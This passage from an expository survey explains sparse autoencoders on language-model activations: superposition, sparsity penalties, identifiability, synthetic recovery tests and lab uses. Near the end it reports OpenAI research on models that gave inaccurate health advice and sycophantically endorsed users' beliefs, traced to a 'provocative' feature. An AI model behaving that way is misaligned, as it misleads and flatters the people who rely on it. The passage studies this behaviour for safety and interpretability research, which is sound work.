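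Their second main assumption decides between the two descriptions by requiring every combination of factor values, within bounded ranges, to be possible. On a rectangular field, any x can occur with any y, but the greatest possible distance depends on the angle, because the corners are further away than the sides. The assumption therefore selects x and y. On a field shaped like a section of a ring, it would select distance and angle instead. The choice depends on which positions the ball can occupy, and people may find the other description more natural.

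This assumption is much weaker than independence. Beds and lamps can be strongly correlated as long as each sometimes appears without the other. Simon and colleagues prove that the factors are identifiable under both main assumptions and the technical condition. This doesn't contradict the 2019 theorem, because their assumptions exclude the generators used in its proof.

Experiments tested the idea by training 720 normalizing flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Half of the flows were trained with a penalty for directions that are not perpendicular. The flows fitted the data about equally well with and without the penalty, but differed greatly in how well they recovered the factors. The table compares the flows with two kinds of VAE on data with six independent factors.

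| Model | Correlation with true factors | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Flow without penalty | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| beta-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Flow with penalty | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The two flows illustrate the theorem well, because a good fit to the data is little evidence that the units match the factors. The penalty worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. But Simon and colleagues built the data to satisfy their assumptions, and mixed uniform samples into the dependent factors so that every combination could occur.

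Scaling up is the main practical obstacle. Computing the penalty requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images. Results were also worse with nine factors, partly because some models folded the latent space onto itself. An extra penalty at the edges of the latent space reduces this problem but requires some prior knowledge of the domain, so the title *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* is a slight overstatement.

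The assumptions are harder to check here. Simon and colleagues define concepts as having perpendicular effects, rather than treating this as a property to verify in a dataset. This simplifies the mathematics, but human concepts need not fit the definition. For example, brighter lighting and paler walls both raise the values of the same pixels, so their effects are not perpendicular, yet people can easily tell them apart.

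The assumption about combinations is easier to examine, because researchers can check whether the learned units' values appear in every combination. But a missing combination may be impossible or just rare. Even if every combination appears, that doesn't prove the units are concepts.

Neither set of assumptions fits the survey's metamaterials. Each pixel is either soft or stiff, so there are no small changes whose effects could be compared. Some patterns also cannot occur together, such as one that needs a stiff centre and one that needs a soft centre.

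More fundamentally, there may be no single correct set of concepts. In *Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective*, Qiu (2022) treats factors as coordinates on the surface formed by the data, and argues that several coordinate systems can be meaningful and that the choice between them is arbitrary. Some familiar concepts cannot belong to the same system, because changes along two coordinates must give the same result in either order. For example, rotating a portrait's subject about the centre of the picture and then shifting it gives a different result from shifting it first. Qiu proves that no function can disentangle such a pair.

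Locatello and colleagues recommend exploring weak supervision, which adds partial information to the images, such as which ones belong together or the order of frames in a video. The people who collect the data can often verify this information without knowing the concepts, but they still have to assume something about which factors stay the same within a group or between frames.

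## Sparse autoencoders on language-model activations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on the assumption that each concept is absent from most inputs, rather than on weak supervision. Researchers often train them on the activations of language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The assumption is plausible for many concepts in text. For example, few tokens relate to DNA or contract law.

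### More concepts than neurons

A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 perpendicular directions, but a language model probably needs many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it gives each concept its own direction and lets the directions overlap slightly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + ... + a_m f_m

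where x is the layer's activation vector, each f is the direction of one concept, and each a is the strength of that concept in the current input. There are far more concepts than neurons, and most of the strengths are zero.

As an invented example, take two neurons that have to represent three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 1 | 0 |
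| Contract law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 changes with all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. Each concept on its own still produces a distinct vector, but if all three are present at full strength, they cancel out and the vector is (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. Superposition would explain why a single neuron can respond to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings.

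### From activations to features and back

An SAE tries to recover the concept directions from the activations alone. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector by a learned matrix, adds a learned constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. The numbers that remain, z, are the strengths of the features. Ideally, only a few of them are above zero for any one token. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises the average of

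‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ... + z_m)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors, and the second, known as the L1 penalty, penalises the total strength of the features. The number λ sets the balance between them. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

A beta-VAE learns its own representation of raw images, whereas an SAE is trained on the activations of a network that has already finished training. A beta-VAE also compresses each image into about ten units, while an SAE has more features than its input has numbers. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for the 2,304 numbers in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. An SAE with so many features could rebuild the activations in countless ways, so which one it learns depends on the sparsity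 penalty. That penalty favours features that are rarely active, whereas a beta-VAE's prior favours independent units.

### How sparsity chooses the axes

Suppose a layer represents thunder and lightning along perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has strength 1 whenever a text mentions it. One dictionary has a feature for each direction. Another has features rotated by 45 degrees, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Strengths cannot be negative, so it also needs a feature along (−0.71, 0.71). The table gives the L1 penalty before multiplying by λ.

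| Text mentions | Separate features | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| Thunder only | 1 | 1.41 |
| Lightning only | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | 2 | 1.41 |

If the two concepts never occur together, rotating the axes raises the sparsity penalty by 41%, so sparsity determines the axes. With independent Gaussian factors, no set of axes was preferred. The decoder is also linear, which rules out the curved remappings in the 2019 theorem.

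If thunder and lightning always occur together, the sparsity penalty is 1.41 for a single merged feature and 2 for separate features, so training for sparsity merges them. An SAE can also have features for thunder, lightning and the combination. Even if the two are only occasionally mentioned together, the combined feature reduces the penalty by 0.59 each time, although using the extra feature for something else might reduce it more. The reduction is just as large for combinations that mean nothing to people as for a meaningful one like a thunderstorm.

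The L1 penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. For a single feature with true strength 1, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2, so at λ = 0.2 the SAE gives a strength of 0.9. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each token, BatchTopK sets one limit for a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns the threshold at which a feature becomes active. Merging features is still advantageous under these designs, because a merged feature counts as one active feature instead of two.

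SAEs first attracted attention because many of their features were easy to read, although this doesn't establish that they are the right features. Early SAEs trained on small models had features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model.

### Do two training runs agree?

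One basic requirement is that training an SAE twice on the same activations should give the same features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require two runs to agree on the dictionary and on which features are active for each input, apart from the order and sign of the features. This test can be run without knowing the true concepts.

Two SAEs can share a dictionary and still activate different features on the same input. Suppose both have features for thunder, lightning and thunderstorms, and each may use at most two features at a time. One could encode a storm as thunder plus lightning, the other as a thunderstorm feature with strength 1.41, and both would rebuild the activations exactly. In an impossibility theorem, Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, whenever one encoder rebuilds the data well, another does equally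 well but activates different features on some inputs.

They also give a condition under which the ambiguity nearly disappears. Take any two observed inputs and all the features that either of them uses. For any strengths z on those features, the dictionary D must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ, which means that the features in question are almost perpendicular. The thunderstorm dictionary fails badly. The difference between its two encodings has a squared length of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 but rebuilds the zero vector, so δ would have to be at least 1. If the condition holds, reconstruction is good and features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, two runs must find nearly the same dictionary and strengths.

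Nelson and colleagues then trained SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and allowed 40 active features per token. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both runs by the number active in either.

| SAE | Departure from the condition | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.183 | 0.63 |
| AbsTopK with a penalty for departures | 0.114 | 0.53 |
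| The same with a more powerful encoder | 0.132 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means the runs share about 23 of their 40 active features. AbsTopK raises this to about 31 by allowing negative strengths, so one feature can represent two opposites. The other results fit the theory less well. Enforcing the condition more strictly reduced the overlap, and the more powerful encoder, which reached 0.997 on artificial data, did worst. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. The condition may well be sound, but it doesn't yet give a reliable method for language models.

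*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers a more favourable explanation of why SAE runs disagree. Some concepts form curves or surfaces instead of single directions. For example, the days of the week lie on a loop. An SAE can cover this loop with several features, each active on one stretch, and different runs may divide it at different points. Both divisions are then valid descriptions. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as descriptions of activations, but accepting it means abandoning the goal of one unit per concept, because only the group of features represents the day of the week.

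### Do SAEs find concepts that are known to be there?

Two SAE training runs could agree on the same features and both be wrong. The true concepts in a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active in each example. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. This was an advantage, because the correct numbers are unknown for a real model.

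Each planted concept occurred in between three in a million and about 6% of the examples. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered 43% of the planted directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered only 7 to 9%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common concepts, which makes sense because representing a concept that occurs 20,000 times as often can reduce the error on 20,000 times as many examples.

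When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem is solvable in principle. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations between concepts would make a realistic test even harder, which is probably true. But their artificial data is harder in another way, because it has fewer dimensions. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and only 0.02 in 2,304, so concepts interfere much more in the artificial data than in a language model. The 7 to 9% is therefore a poor estimate of how much SAEs miss in language models. It does show that an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding the right concepts.

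Even TopK's success depends on the choice of k, and nobody knows the right value for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, cites a synthetic experiment in which TopK recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with partly random ones. The closest matches were SAEs whose feature directions started random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points.

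| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To compute the interpretability score, a language model writes a short description of a feature from the passages that activate it most. A second model uses the description to guess which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Half of them do and the other half are random, so a vague description such as "measurements" may be enough to tell them apart. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend harder tests that include passages similar to the activating ones but without the concept.

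The partly random SAEs still have a lot of room to learn, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point. Completely fixed random directions explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, but they matched the trained SAE on predicting concepts at one of the settings. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

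A test that random features can pass is poor evidence of whether trained features are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a conclusion about SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures in SAEBench, the standard collection, and found that two of them can give an SAE worse scores the longer it trains.

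### Does each concept have one feature?

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on sentences they generated with chosen values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and applied the DCI scores to several kinds of SAE. Disentanglement was high, meaning most features were informative about only one concept. Completeness was low, that is, each concept was spread over many features. A classifier's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten features.

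The sparsity penalty causes some of this splitting. The word "was" is always in the past tense, so an SAE can lower this penalty by building the past tense into its feature for "was" and leaving the general past-tense feature off. The general feature then means "past tense, except in words with their own feature". Researchers call this absorption. Because of it, an inactive feature is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

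Mueller and colleagues then set the feature most strongly correlated with each concept to five times its highest normal strength and measured the effects with classifiers on the model's final layer. The target concept usually became more likely, but so did unrelated ones. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target by the total change in unrelated concepts. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the SAEs and models. At a score of 0.25, the unrelated changes add up to four times the change in the target. That total covers seven to nine unrelated values, such as "negative sentiment" or "science", so on average each of them moved about half as much as the target.

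The features hardly interfered with one another, since changing two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. But each feature on its own affected several concepts, which the high disentanglement scores had not shown.

Five times the normal maximum is an extreme intervention, and it may push the activations into a region that the model never normally uses. The feature that best detects a concept may also differ from the one that controls it in the output. But Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that even removing an active feature rarely changed the model's predictions in a consistent direction across different texts. This is expected for some concepts. A feature for "repeat the earlier word" should favour a different word each time, so its varying effect doesn't disqualify it as a concept, although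 it does make the feature a poor way to control the model's output.

### How laboratories use SAEs now

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. Classifiers that used a few features did worse than ordinary linear classifiers on the original activations. The team concluded that current SAEs are far from finding a definitive set of true concepts, doubted that such a set exists, and made SAE research a lower priority.

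Interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers. This is a fair point, because "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts in the model. In the same project, the SAE also exposed misleading correlations in the team's data, although simpler methods might have found them too.

The team has since shifted its focus from completely reverse-engineering models to more practical goals, as Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Google DeepMind (2025) still released SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, as part of Gemma Scope 2.

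OpenAI uses SAEs to look for the causes of bad behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied one model that had learned to give inaccurate health advice and another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, they compared good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated which features contributed most to the difference. The same feature ranked first for both models. Amplifying it in a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%.

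Nobody had specified this feature in advance, so it is a good example of what SAEs can discover. Its meaning is not entirely clear, because the passages that activated it most were long political arguments, but amplifying it produced aggressive and inflammatory answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature, which only loosely describes both the passages and the answers.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) is more positive, calling SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". In practice, though, a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features concern uninteresting things such as syntax. One experimental remedy is to average the model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. When a model got a number puzzle wrong, the strongest features of an ordinary SAE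 were about numbers, while the strongest feature of the SAE trained on averages was about incorrect answers to such puzzles.

Anthropic is also trying an alternative that doesn't use a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Like sparse autoencoders, it needs no labelled concepts, but it isn't designed to give each concept its own unit.

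### The network stays the same

The survey's constraint requires all the information about a concept in a layer to pass through one neuron. An SAE leaves the network's neurons and connections unchanged. Even a perfect past-tense feature would therefore only describe the network, and later layers would still receive the original mixed activations. Concept whitening, by contrast, builds the aligned axes into the network.

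If a network passes on only an SAE's reconstruction of its activations, all the information that reaches the later layers has to go through the features. But an SAE that explains 85% of the variance discards the other 15%, which may include something the model needs. Researchers measuring the effect of changing a feature therefore often add this reconstruction error back, as Mueller and colleagues did. This keeps the error from distorting the experiment, but it also lets information about a concept bypass the features.

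Inserting the SAE would not be enough to satisfy the constraint either if the past tense is spread over ten features. An engineer who trained an SAE on the network that predicts band gaps might well recognise some of the patterns it finds, but would still have to test whether the network's predictions depend on them.
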